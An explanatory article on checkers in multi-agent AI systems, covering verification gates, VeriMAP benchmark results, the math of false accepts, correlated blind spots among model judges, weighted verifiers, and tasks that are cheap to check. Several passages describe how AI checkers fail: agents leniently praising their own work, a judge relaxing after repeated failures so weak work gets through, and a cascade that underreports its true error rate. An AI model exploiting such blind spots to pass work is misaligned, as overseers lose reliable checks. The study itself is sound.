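# Checking the work of multi-agent AI systems: verification, evaluation gaming and tasks that are cheap to check

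## What does a checker do in a system of several AI agents?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each driven by a language model, that divide a task and pass messages to one another. One may plan the work, several may carry out parts of it, and another may put the parts together. Developers use such systems for work that takes many steps, such as writing software, searching the web and analysing company accounts. Language models make mistakes, and a program can build on a mistake made by an earlier one. Many designs therefore include a checker, which examines a piece of work and determines whether the rest of the system may use it.

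Each agent in a multi-agent system is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a goal, calls a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, reads the result and picks the next call, until it judges that it has finished. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the policy for combining results and stopping. The system is multi-agent if A contains two or more agents. Under this definition, an agent that rereads and criticises its own draft still counts as one agent, because everything happens inside one loop.

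The generator is the agent whose work is checked, and the checker is whatever accepts or rejects that work. The work's correctness depends on the ground truth, meaning the facts themselves, not on what either of them concludes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A checker that reads only the closing message can make a mistake that one querying the database would avoid.

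A checker also needs a specification, a written statement of what counts as a correct result. *Specifications* (2024) splits this into a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify that a solution does so. In ordinary software, the first is a requirements document and the second is a set of tests. The two don't always match. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for the file in one particular place, so a competent agent can fail by saving the script somewhere else.

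A scorer is the program or model that assigns a result in a test. *Scorers*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which maintains the evaluation software Inspect, lists the usual methods: extract an answer from the text, measure how close the text is to a target, ask another model, or apply some other rule, such as whether the output is a valid file of a given type. A score is evidence about the ground truth, but it can be wrong. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the test's designers had expected.

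### Programs, model judges and people

A checker can be a program, a model or a person. A program runs tests, compares strings or inspects a database. It gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it may reject a correct answer in a form its writer did not foresee. Afoud and Wu (2026), who propose in *VReAct* to make checking a fixed layer of agent design, point out that a program also accepts every error its rule does not cover.

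A model judge is a language model that checks work. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge for agents that work under a written policy. Before each action that changes data, the judge reads the pending action, the policy and the conversation so far, marks each requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the action. Judges can assess open-ended work that programs cannot. They cost more than programs, their verdicts vary between runs, and they make systematic errors, so developers calibrate them against human judgments.

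People supply the standard for that calibration, but they are slow and expensive, and many tasks need an expert. They still often end up as the checker by default. *Specifications* notes that when nobody has written down how to verify a result, the application depends on humans to evaluate it, partly because the task description leaves out context that only they have.

Program checks and judges combine well in sequence. Afoud and Wu run the free program checks first and call a judge only on work that passes, which also lets them count how many corrections each kind of check produces.

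### Where a checker can sit

Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements of agents. How the agents are connected largely determines where a checker can see their work. The overhead column gives the study's measure of how much extra coordination each arrangement needs compared with a single agent.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Natural places for a checker | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
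| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator and never to its peers | Each finished output, on its way to the aggregator | 58% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator hands out work and collects it | The plan, every returned subtask, the final result | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent debates with every other in rounds | Messages between peers, the answer they agree on | 263% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the work, and agents also exchange some messages directly | As in the centralized case, plus the direct messages, which bypass the orchestrator | 515% |

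In the independent system that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joined the outputs together without comparing them, so no checking took place. In the centralized system, the orchestrator is an obvious checkpoint because every result passes through it, and Ω determines, among other things, whether it may overrule an agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey, also describes supervisors as checkpoints, but adds that a supervisor is a single point of failure. Peers in a decentralized system could check each other, but the survey reports that agents able to detect a peer's error often have no instruction to object, and that explicitly prompting them to challenge suspicious outputs recovers some of the lost performance. As a result, the arrangements differ in how far errors spread.

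A check in one place can miss what a check elsewhere would catch. Afoud and Wu give an example from a set of questions that each take four linked lookups. The question asks for the son of the Italian navigator in English service who explored the east coast of the continent where one Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan split the question into four subtasks. The first correctly found Guadalajara, in Mexico. The second was to find the navigator father of the person whose name people associate with that region, and it returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third treated Caviglia as a region, looked for the explorer of its east coast, and returned James Cook. The fourth searched until the budget ran out and found nothing.

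Every subtask check passed, because each answer was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved paragraph. The check on the final answer never ran, because there was no final answer. The fault was in how the plan joined the steps, since subtask two produces a person but subtask three needs a region. A few lines of code comparing those types would have stopped the chain at the third step, but the pilot had no such check.

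### What happens after the verdict

A system can use a checker's verdict to accept work, reject it, or send it back for another try with feedback. PolicyGuard, for example, rejects an action by blocking it, and its judge returns a reason of one to three sentences that the agent can act on.

A system can also have the generator make several attempts and use the checker to pick the best. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents a checker for this purpose that collects executable evidence about each finished run before giving a verdict. On 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was more accurate than the strongest competing model judge. Picking the best attempt is in one respect easier than accepting or rejecting each one, because the checker only has to rank them. But the system will return something even when every attempt is wrong, unless the checker can also reject them all.

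Finally, the system can pass the case to a person, though how much this helps depends on the information that comes with it. In Afoud and Wu's design, a run that cannot succeed ends by reporting which check the work failed and on what evidence, which gives a reviewer a place to start. A plain agent that runs out of budget leaves the reviewer a long transcript to read.

### What makes a verdict binding

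An advisory verdict is one that the generator may ignore. Afoud and Wu set out four conditions for a check that has real force.

- Externality: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- Authority: a controller, which is ordinary program code, enforces the verdict, so the generator cannot proceed past a rejection.
- Pairing: each checker inspects work at exactly one level (a single step, the way the steps fit together, or the final answer), so a rejection also shows where the fault arose and how much to redo.
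- Bounded termination: the number of rejections at each level is finite, and when it runs out the system declines to answer and names the level that failed. It does not fall back on a worse answer.

A checker with this authority is a gate. Afoud and Wu use "gate" only for checks written as program code, but a judge or a person can have the same authority if the controller enforces their decisions.

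A separate checker helps because agents often judge their own work too leniently. An engineer at Anthropic, writing in March 2026 about a system that builds whole web applications, found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Moving the judgement to a separate agent did not by itself remove the leniency, but tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of itself. The two agents agreed on what "done" meant before any coding began, and each criterion had a hard threshold. If any score fell below its threshold, that stretch of work failed and the generator got detailed feedback.

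Designers seem most tempted to relax the condition of bounded termination. *EngiAgent* (2026), a system for open-ended engineering problems, tells its judge to adopt more lenient standards after more than eight consecutive failed verifications. This keeps the system from looping forever, but it also lets a generator get weak work through by failing often enough. Whoever receives the result may not know which standard it met.

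Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they have little evidence for their own design. They ran a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on five questions, twice each. The plain agent answered none of the ten, while a version with program checks answered eight and declined the other two. The second pass gave the same results as the first, so this amounts to four questions out of five. The version with checks also had loop controls, such as a rule against repeating an identical tool call, and that rule alone might explain why it did not get stuck. No configuration produced a confidently wrong answer, so the pilot tests whether agents stop for a stated reason but gives almost no evidence on whether checks catch plausible errors.

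### Checking an output and evaluating a system

The checks described so far apply to single outputs while the work is under way, and their verdicts change what the system does next. A benchmark evaluation measures how good the system is as a whole. Developers run the system on many tasks, usually several times each because results vary, and receive the average result. Anthropic stresses that such a test measures the model together with the software around it. The benchmark therefore also measures any checkers in the system.

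Both activities rely on a scorer, which, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, turns what a model did on one sample into a verdict that the software then aggregates. The same kind of scorer can serve in either place. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, passes a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, and an agent could run similar tests before handing in its work. Usually, a benchmark's designers know the answer in advance or have written tests for it, whereas a checker in live use has to work from the specification and whatever evidence it can gather. Scorers can fail in both settings, for example when the scoring code has a bug or the grading model doesn't return a verdict.

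### A worked example: VeriMAP

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes the checks together with the subtasks. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, splits the task into subtasks and records which ones need the output of others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the expected outputs and adds a set of checks. It writes short Python tests for precise requirements and instructions for a model judge for questions of meaning.

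An executor, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, then works on one subtask at a time. It receives the subtask's instruction and the earlier outputs it needs, but never the overall task. If any check fails, the executor receives the error trace or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to three attempts. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the record of the failure and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. After five such rounds, the system stops and reports failure.

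One of their problems comes from a mathematics olympiad. Take the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0.

Is there a real number x₀ that is never a solution, whatever the value of a? Solving for a gives

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4).

The denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the executor concluded that both numbers qualify. But x = −2 also makes the numerator zero, and the original equation then holds for every a, so only 2 is right. A generic judge, which saw only the output of the preceding step, accepted the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had also passed the original expression from the first step to the third and written a Python check on which unknowns remained in it. The check failed, and with that feedback the executor answered correctly on its next attempt.

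Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system without checks, that same system with a generic judge whose only criterion was each subtask's instruction, and GPT-4.1 working alone with tools. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | No checks | Generic judge | VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions on news articles) | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
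| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 90.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 40.8 |

Planned checks gained about 12 points over the generic judge on both Olympiads and BigCodeBench-Hard, though BigCodeBench-Hard has only 74 test problems, so the gain there is nine problems. The generic judge added nothing on that set because by the end it had accepted every program, including the wrong ones on 71.6% of the problems and the correct ones on the other 28.4%.

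The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planned checks, because the system without checks also lacked VeriMAP's structured, named outputs, which probably help on their own by making handoffs cleaner. GPT-4.1 working alone nearly matched VeriMAP on Olympiads, so much of the checks' benefit there came from raising a cheap executor to the planner's level.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version of VeriMAP that ran through its plan only once and passed failed outputs on to the next subtask. The checks were the same, but accuracy fell from 41.2% to 32.0% on Olympiads and from 40.5% to 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard. Some of that drop must come from losing the extra attempts that a rejection normally triggers.

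How well the design works also depends on what kind of check the planner can write. The planner wrote an average of about 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard but almost none on MultiHopRAG, where it relied on judges instead. With OpenAI's o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP still beat the generic judge on the hard programming and mathematics sets but scored below it on MultiHopRAG, by 10 and 14 points respectively. Even on Olympiads, with GPT-4.1 as planner, a wrong answer got past the planned checks on 55.4% of problems, compared with 65.4% for the generic judge.

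## How much does a checker improve the output, and when do more checkers stop helping?

Three numbers determine how much a single checker improves a system's output. The base rate p is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before checking. The false-accept rate a is the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes. The true-accept rate b is the share of correct outputs that it passes, so 1 − b is the false-reject rate.

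Out of N outputs, Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. The checker passes Npb of the correct ones and N(1 − p)a of the wrong ones. The share r of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

r = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Suppose a generator answers a hard task correctly 5% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct, and 45 of those pass. The other 950 are wrong, and 95 of those pass. The checker therefore accepts 140 answers, of which 45, or 32%, are correct. That is more than six times the generator's accuracy, but about two-thirds of the accepted answers are still wrong. Because the checker accepts 14% of answers, a system that retries until one passes needs about seven attempts per accepted answer, and about 22 per correct accepted answer.

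With the same checker, a larger share of accepted answers are correct when the task is easier for the generator. If the generator is right half the time, 90% of accepted answers are correct, and if it is right 90% of the time, almost 99% are. Good results on an easy test set are therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on a hard task.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one:

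r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × b / a.

When a checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by b/a, which is 9 in the example. If a and b are equal, the odds stay the same, as with VeriMAP's generic judge on the harder programming set. On hard tasks, false accepts matter much more than false rejects. If the example checker never rejected a correct answer, 34% of accepted answers would be correct instead of 32%. To reach 90%, the example checker would have to cut its false-accept rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

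Retrying can give worse results than the formula predicts, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right 10% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half, so that p still averages 5%. On the first half, 50% of accepted answers are correct. On the second half, the checker passes a wrong answer after ten attempts on average. If the system retries every question until an answer passes, only 25% of its final answers are correct. Limiting the number of attempts helps, because the system reaches the limit more often on questions the generator never gets right.

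### The false-accept rate depends on the generator

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found that *a* changes a great deal with whose work the checker examines. They had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes solve school mathematics problems, then asked GPT-4o mini whether each solution was correct. GPT-4o mini received the problem and the worked solution but not the official answer, which the researchers used to count its mistakes.

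GPT-4o mini passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from a generator with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the three largest generators, where the differences were within the margin of error. The rate probably rises because better generators make subtler mistakes. Upgrading the generator therefore raises p, but it also raises a, which cancels some of the benefit.

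A stronger checker accepts fewer wrong answers, but it can also reject correct ones. On hard competition problems, a generator with 7 billion parameters was wrong 39% of the time. As checkers, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of those wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% but rejected 46% of all answers. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers and that about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 61% before checking. The sample had only about 78 wrong answers, so the 5% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

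Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected work. Rajput and colleagues studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every query and an expensive model replaces the answers that the checker rejects. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, the cascade uses the expensive model on nearly half its queries, which removes much of the reason for using a cascade.

### Several gates in a row

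Adding a second gate and returning only answers that pass both also reduces false accepts. Suppose that, among wrong answers and among correct answers alike, passing one gate doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Then each gate multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by b/a, which adds ln(b/a) to the log-odds. On the hard task above, 32% of accepted answers are correct after one gate, 81% after two and 97.5% after three. The share of wrong answers falls exponentially as gates are added, but the system needs more attempts to get an answer through, about 20 with two gates and 27 with three.

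Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, takes this rule from work by Hidayet Aksu, who calls it the Odds Law, and works out what happens without independence. Some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. Let α be the probability that a gate passes one particular wrong answer, and assume for now that gates never refuse a correct answer. A wrong answer gets through k gates with probability α^k. Averaged over all the generator's wrong answers, the share that gets through is m, the average of α^k, which statisticians call the k-th moment of α. So the formula becomes

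r = p / (p + (1 − p)m).

With one gate, m equals a. With more gates, m depends on how much α varies. Suppose a gate passes 30% of wrong answers on average. If every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing each gate, two gates pass 9% of them. But if 30% of wrong answers always pass and the other 70% never do, 30% get through no matter how many gates there are.

Han's main example lies between these extremes. The generator is right half the time, each gate passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

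| Gates | Correct, if errors were independent | Correct, with correlated errors | How far independence understates failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | not at all |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 times |

The two predictions agree at the first gate, so even careful measurement of that gate won't show a developer that extrapolating from it will give the wrong result. They diverge after that because each gate removes the mistakes that are easiest to catch, so later gates receive harder cases, even though they are no worse than the first. By Han's formulas, the first gate passes 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 51%, the third 62% and the tenth 86%.

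When errors are correlated, adding gates still reduces failures, but much more slowly than when errors are independent. Going from five gates to ten would cut the failure rate about 400-fold with independent errors. With the correlated errors in this example, it cuts the rate only from 4.7% to 1.8%, and even when there are already many gates, each doubling reduces failures only about threefold.

All of these numbers come from a mathematical model, and Han tested the method only on synthetic data. Estimating the correlation from eight verdicts on each wrong answer gave a predicted accuracy of 95.4% after five gates, and the true figure was 95.3%. This is evidence that the estimation procedure works when the model's assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether real checkers satisfy them. The model also uses a single number, α, for everything the gates have in common, which suits repeated calls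 to one checker better than a chain of quite different ones.

### Blind spots and over-strict gates

Some wrong answers may pass every time. If a share c of the generator's wrong answers has α = 1, then m can never fall below c, and the accuracy of what comes out can never exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)c).

However many gates of this kind are added, they can multiply the generator's odds of being right by at most 1/c, where c is the share of its errors that lie in the blind spot. If the generator is right half the time and 10% of its errors lie in the blind spot, accuracy cannot exceed 91%. On the hard task, where the generator is right 5% of the time, the same blind spot limits accuracy to 34%, and a blind spot of 1% limits it to 84%. This limit is hard to estimate in practice. In Han's simulations, five verdicts on each wrong answer were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors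 that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

Extra gates can also make results worse. In Han's second example, gates treat wrong answers as before but also reject some correct ones. They pass 67% of correct answers on average, but are more likely to reject certain kinds, such as working code in an unusual style. The first gate is useful because it passes correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. If errors were independent, accuracy would be 98.2% after five gates and close to 100% after twenty.

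The cause is again the mix of answers that reach the later gates. By the sixth gate, most remaining wrong answers are of the kind that nearly always passes, while few correct answers are that likely to pass. The sixth gate passes about 78% of the wrong answers that reach it and about 76% of the correct ones, so it lowers the odds that a passed answer is correct. Even at the best point, after five gates, the checks have refused more than four-fifths of all the correct answers.

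Han suggests that a system avoids this problem if it can generate a new answer after each rejection, because false rejections then only lead to extra attempts. That seems too optimistic, because the system still returns whatever passes the gates, and the accuracy of those answers depends on b as well as a.

### How correlated are real models' errors?

The overlap between models' mistakes determines whether the independent or the correlated prediction is closer to real systems. Han's main evidence for large blind spots is Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which Han cites as showing that 64.5% of self-generated errors survive self-checking across 14 open models. Han misreads the paper, and its experiment supports a narrower claim.

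Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot is the relative drop in how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. In most of these tests the models had not made the errors themselves, so the figure does not estimate how many of their own mistakes they miss.

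Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is closer to what a checker built from the same model would face, and the result is discouraging. But reaching the right answer is harder than rejecting a wrong one, so the roughly 90% left uncorrected is not a false-accept rate. The test also doesn't show why the models failed, because they may not have known enough to recognise the mistakes whether presented as the user's or their own.

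The gap between the two positions seems to come mostly from training. Tsui found that the training data for ordinary chat models contain almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake and going back to correct it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training one model further on about 5,300 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, which train on long chains of trial and correction, had little or no gap. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the problem, because a second agent receives the first one's output as somebody else's work. That would remove the effect of position, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that neither agent can recognise.

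Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that overlap directly, with nine model judges from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

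k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding further judges of the same kind could never take it past 1/φ, or about 2.6, and the first five judges already provide 1.96.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. Still, the panel would have reached about 94% on the first set if its judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates.

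Choosing judges from different companies rather than the same one lowered the average correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and the effective number of judges fell to 1.94.

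Unlike majority voting, a series of gates requires every checker to agree. Kohli's data give a rough idea of how well this works. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Requiring unanimity therefore raises accuracy from 72% to 91%, but it means setting aside about two-thirds of the items.

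These are classification and preference tasks, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible views that the models have in common. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Kohli did not test checking code or long reports, where the correlations may be different.

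To get past the ceiling, Han recommends making the checker differ from the generator in model family, type of input or source of evidence. Kohli's results suggest that changing the model family helps little, at least among large general-purpose models. Changing the evidence, for instance by running the code instead of reading it, seems more promising because the verdict then depends less on what the models have in common.

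To study the link between generator and checker, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*. They measured how much more often each pair of models failed the same question than its difficulty would predict. They gave easy questions more weight because two capable models failing an easy question together is stronger evidence of a link than both failing a hard one. They also measured how often each pair chose the same wrong option. On both measures, they found strong links within families and some across them, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

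The researchers then used three of the models as judges on different subjects. The more a judge's failures overlapped with a generator's, the less accurate its approvals of that generator's answers tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.5. The same overlap scores also predicted the accuracy of approvals on a separate set of mathematics problems, with a correlation of about 0.45. This pattern would be expected if shared blind spots cause false accepts. But accuracy among approved answers also falls when the generator has a lower base rate, even if a and b stay the same, so differences in the generators' ability may explain part of the result.

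### Combining many weak checkers

If adding checkers with equal votes gains little, weighting them might gain more. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 checkers. Some are model judges and others are reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose the one it rated most likely to be correct.

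Weaver estimates each checker's reliability from how often the checkers agree, using very few labelled answers. If two checkers err independently, the rate at which both approve an answer depends only on the base rate of correct answers and each checker's accuracy. Thirty-three checkers form 528 pairs, which gives plenty of equations for estimating the accuracies. Weaver takes the base rate from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions, often only five to ten. It then converts each score to a yes or no, drops the checkers that carry too little information, and combines the remaining votes by the odds rule, which gives more weight to more accurate checkers.

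The averages below cover four question sets in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The hardest, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions.

| How the system picks an answer | Average | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| The most common of 100 answers, with no checker | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
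| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver comes close to the score of a perfect checker, and it puts Llama 3.3 70B slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 86.7% with a single answer. The plain average does badly partly because its ten reward models vary in quality and partly because they are a smaller and different set of checkers from Weaver's. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared weighted and plain averages of the same checkers, weighting added 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the questions. Adding checkers one at a time, in order of accuracy, gained up to 8.5 points over the best single checker, but the gains shrank as the number grew. The researchers attribute this slowdown to biases that the checkers share on hard questions.

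These results seem to conflict with Kohli's, where no method of combining votes helped much. Weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's score on the first set from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another method, which estimates accuracy from agreement among the judges, much as Weaver does, lowered the score to 70.7%. Across four sets, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

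Part of the answer is probably that weights only help when checkers differ in quality. Weaver's best and worst checkers differed by up to 37.5 points, while the error rates of Kohli's nine judges ranged from 28% to 36%. Weaver also has the easier task of ranking answers, so it can be overconfident about all of them and still put a correct one first.

Kuai and colleagues tried to correct for shared errors by giving less weight to judges whose mistakes overlapped with each other's or with the generator's. With three judges, majority voting was right on 84.7% of cases. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, and adding the penalty for overlap reached 88.2%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from knowing which judges were more accurate. That fits Kohli's finding that better ways of counting votes cannot recover information that none of the judges has.

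### Training a generator on a checker's verdicts

A checker's blind spot can have longer-lasting effects when developers use its verdicts to train the generator. In the cascades that Rajput and colleagues studied, each rejected answer produces a corrected one from the expensive model. Developers can train the cheap model on those corrections, so that it fails less often and the system needs the expensive model less. But the training data includes only mistakes that the checker caught, because the ones it missed go straight to users.

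The share of all answers that are wrong and pass the checker is (1 − p)a. Rajput and colleagues argue that training on the rejected answers reduces the errors the checker can detect but leaves this share roughly unchanged, except for improvements that happen to carry over to the errors it misses. Delivered errors would then level off above zero, however long the training continued.

They could not confirm the floor with real models because training on school mathematics problems made the cheap models worse with every teacher they tried. In one such run, with a 7-billion-parameter generator, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the error rate the cascade reported, based on the checker's own verdicts, stayed near 3%. The exact figures could differ in another run, but even the lowest true rate was far above the reported one.

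The evidence for the floor comes from a simulation in which a small classifier sorts items into ten classes. Its checker accepts everything in a fixed region that covers 70% of possible inputs. At the start, the classifier is wrong on 44% of items and the checker passes 76% of its errors, so 33% of delivered answers are wrong. After eight rounds of training on corrected rejections, 25% are still wrong. If the classifier also trains on accepted answers as though they were all correct, the figure is 30%, because it learns to repeat the mistakes that the checker missed. With a perfect checker, the figure is zero. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stays between 4% and 5% in both runs with the imperfect checker.

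Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that a floor follows almost automatically from how they built the simulation, so the comparisons between possible remedies are more informative. Using four checkers with independently placed blind regions, any of which could reject an answer, cut the false-accept rate from 76% to 40% and the floor from 25% to 14%, but required four checks per item. Although the blind regions were independent by design, the four checkers together let through more than the 24% expected from multiplying the sizes of those regions, because they sometimes accepted the same wrong answer outside them. Comparing a random 40% of items with the true answers lowered the floor only to 22%, since most of those comparisons fell on items that the checker could already judge.

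## Which kinds of task are cheap to check?

A task is cheap to check if checking an output takes far less work than producing it and the check is rarely wrong. Both the work and the error rate depend on the task as well as on the models. For some tasks, a few lines of code separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while for others a careful check takes longer than doing the work again.

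*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, and harder. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished one only means comparing it with the clues and looking for repeated digits in 27 groups of nine cells. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can claim in a few seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years.

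Wei, an AI researcher, is mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for this kind of training.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a system can check many solutions at the same time.
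- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by quality as well as pass or fail them.

These properties also matter for a checker inside a multi-agent system. A low-noise checker rarely accepts bad work or rejects good work. Speed and scale determine how many attempts the system can check, and a continuous score helps it pick the best one.

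Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He expects solvable problems with all five properties to fall within a few years. His evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them so far. But as Wei notes, benchmark designers prefer tasks they can score, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly criticises tests of long tasks for including too little work with unclear goals or outcomes.

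A task can also be quick to check but hard to solve. A program can confirm a correct password instantly, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so the task lacks a continuous reward. Even a problem that has one may be only partly checkable. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, a problem on which Google's AlphaEvolve made progress by generating many solutions and scoring them. A program can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, but it can't confirm in the same way that no smaller one exists.

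Sutton (2001) argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can't build up reliable knowledge, or keep it correct, unless it has its own way of checking what it knows. Early chess programs relied on rules written by people, which became brittle as they multiplied. Programs that searched ahead could test each move by its consequences, and they prevailed. But IBM's chess computer Deep Blue still scored positions with a function tuned by people, which it could not check itself. The same problem arises when one agent's tests check another agent's code, since something else has to check the tests.

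### Certificates and random checks

Computer scientists describe part of this asymmetry with the class NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). A completed grid is a certificate that a Sudoku has a solution, and two factors greater than 1 are a certificate that a number is composite. The class P contains the problems that a program can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

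A certificate, or short proof, for a "yes" answer doesn't provide one for a "no" answer. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a very large one has none. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. Similarly, a single flaw refutes the claim that a piece of code contains no security flaws, but no single observation confirms it.

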